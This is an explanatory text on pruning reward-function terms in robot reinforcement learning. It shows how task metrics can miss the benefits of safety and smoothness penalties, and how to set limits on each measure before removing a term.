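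Starting with a short reward function and adding terms has the opposite weakness from pruning, because it can miss terms that only help together. In the drawer example, the terms for reaching the handle and pulling it were useless without each other. A designer who tried adding each one separately would see no improvement and might reject both. Pruning would keep both, because removing either one ruins the score.

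### Terms that the main metric does not measure

The main danger in pruning is removing a term whose benefits the task metric doesn't measure. Such a term may reduce wear on the motors, keep people safe or help a policy trained in simulation work on a real robot. If the designer looks only at success in simulation, the term will seem useless or even harmful.

In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-kilogram humanoid to copy recorded human movements. Their standard reward penalizes effort (torque, joint speed and joint acceleration) and jerkiness (changes in the commands and torques). They compared it with a version that drops all these penalties but keeps the ones for exceeding physical limits and for slipping feet. The action rate in the table is the average squared change in the commands from one step to the next. All values are averages over three training seeds.

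| Version | Success on ordinary movements | Success on harder movements | Action rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 |
| No effort or jerkiness penalties | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 |
| Final method | 99.26% | 94.89% | 1.03 |

The policy succeeded more often without the penalties, with over 40% fewer failures on the harder movements. But its commands became so jerky that the researchers considered it unfit for a real robot. Because they removed the penalties as a group, the comparison doesn't show which ones kept the movement smooth.

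The penalties discouraged the sudden, forceful movements that some of the recordings require. The final method removes them from the reward and controls jerkiness in other ways. One is a separate loss, applied while training a specialist for fast movements, that penalizes abrupt changes in the rate at which commands change. This allows a large movement as long as it builds up gradually. The final policy keeps most of the gain in success, but its action rate is still almost twice that of the standard version.

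This kind of jerkiness can raise a policy's score in simulation. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning tends to exploit rapid changes in the commands to score well on a task, and that the resulting policies can fail on real robots. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in *DrEureka*, the successor to *Eureka*. A robot can often raise its simulation score by overworking its motors, so a search that selects by that score favours rewards without safety terms. They therefore ask the language model for safety terms from the start. Pruning by simulation score would again favour rewards without those terms.

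Some protective terms look harmful because they make learning harder. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) trains a humanoid to stand up in two stages, first with few restrictions and then with the smoothness and safety terms needed for a real robot. With all the restrictions applied from the start, the robot never learned to get up. Without the second stage, it could get up to some extent, but its movements were too rough and unsafe for a real robot. Someone who tested these terms only in single-stage training would conclude that they should be deleted, when the better fix here is to introduce them later.

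The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes HoST, a controller that got a real humanoid robot to its feet in all 20 trials across four settings. After its developers removed a component that keeps the policy's output smooth, it succeeded in 11 of 20. Chance variation between trials is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The component was part of the training loss, not a reward term, so the result shows that smoothness matters on hardware but doesn't measure the effect of any reward term.

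### High scores for strange behaviour

A metric can also miss what people care about even when all the design work happens in simulation. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested this with human ratings of 257 clips from 22 tasks. The raters scored each clip on a five-point scale for whether the robot completed the task, and scored most clips for whether it moved naturally. They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

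The clips included the nine humanoid policies mentioned earlier, which all looked unnatural to the raters despite scoring above 75% on the *reference reward*, the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling. Some of the robots flailed wildly. To check whether the learning algorithm caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped facing backward and one that rocked in place. These earned similar scores, so the problem was the reference reward.

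In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a second reward included with the benchmark, which represents human preferences, so a designer who checked both would have noticed the problem.

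If a designer pruned a walking reward using a metric that scores hopping backward highly, a term that encourages a natural gait could easily look redundant. These experiments didn't prune a reward function.

The study is small, and both raters co-wrote the paper, so its more detailed figures are uncertain. The raters agreed well on whether a task was complete, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but less well on naturalness, at 0.54. Still, rocking in place clearly isn't walking, and the force on the patient's arm was measured independently of the raters.

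Video is also a poor way to judge some kinds of safety, because a viewer can't easily see how hard a robot arm is pressing. The raters' completion scores correlated strongly with the benchmark's on simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but only weakly on the care tasks (0.36). Replacing the raters with a language model that takes images as input didn't solve this. The model's completion scores were furthest from the benchmark's on the best policies, with an average gap of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. A designer pruning a reward that already works would be comparing policies like these.

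### Setting limits before deleting terms

To avoid these mistakes, before testing any removals the designer can write down each term's purpose, choose a measure for it and decide how much worse that measure may get. The following limits for the robot in the running example are illustrative.

| Measure | Full reward | Limit for a shorter reward |
|---|---|---|
| Courses completed | 70% | At least 65% |
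| Average power | 300 watts | At most 330 watts |
| Collisions per time step | 0.02 | At most 0.025 |
| Falls after a hard sideways push | 4% | At most 8% |
| Largest force on a foot | 350 newtons | Never above 500 newtons |

A reward function with fewer terms still has to keep the robot within every limit the designer has set. If removing a term raises the completion rate to 80% but the robot sometimes lands with a force of 600 newtons, which is over the limit, the designer restores the term. A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee good results on the others. In *RuN*, a humanoid trained without the task reward could still copy human movement but no longer followed speed commands.

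*SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot arms to handle objects around obstacles, measures how often the robot completes its task and how often it does so safely. In one test, the full system completed the task in 60% of attempts and completed it safely in 48%. Without the part that estimates the penalty for unsafe actions, safe completions fell to 38%. Without the reward for progress on the task, both rates fell to 3%. The safe rate fell too because it counts only completed attempts.

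Keeping the whole confidence interval for an average, such as the completion rate, within the limit takes many runs. If scores vary by 5 points between runs, showing that a loss is smaller than 5 points takes about nine runs per version, even when the measured difference is zero. Showing that it is smaller than 2 points takes about 50. A designer who can't do that many runs has to accept a looser limit or keep the term.

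An average can hide a rare accident. The scratching policy could press gently in almost every time step and still injure the patient once, so the limit on such dangers should apply to the worst moment of every trial. Even then, a robot that has no accidents in 300 independent trials could have a true accident rate as high as 1%. Jain and Linares required their docking spacecraft to stay out of the forbidden zone on every seed, and it did so in all ten training runs with the full set of edits. That is a strict test, but ten successes are still compatible with about one training run in four producing an unsafe controller.

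Ordinary trials may not test a protective term. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) uses one penalty that applies only when a foot lands with a force above 1,100 newtons, and another that applies only when a foot near the ground moves up or down faster than 1.5 metres per second. A well-trained robot might never trigger either one on flat ground. Both terms would then be zero in its log, whether they had helped train the robot to land softly or had never made any difference.

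To check whether a penalty on landing force is needed, the designer can retrain the robot without it and test both versions in situations likely to trigger it, such as stepping off a ledge, carrying a heavy load or recovering from a push. The program should still log landing force after the penalty is removed. If hard landings become more common, the penalty was helping to prevent them, even if the robot still finishes every course.

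These tests can't cover everything that might happen on a real robot, so the evidence needed to remove a term should depend on what the term protects. Keeping an unneeded penalty on landing force adds one more weight to tune, but removing a necessary one could break a leg joint. If the tests leave real doubt about such a term, the designer should keep it.
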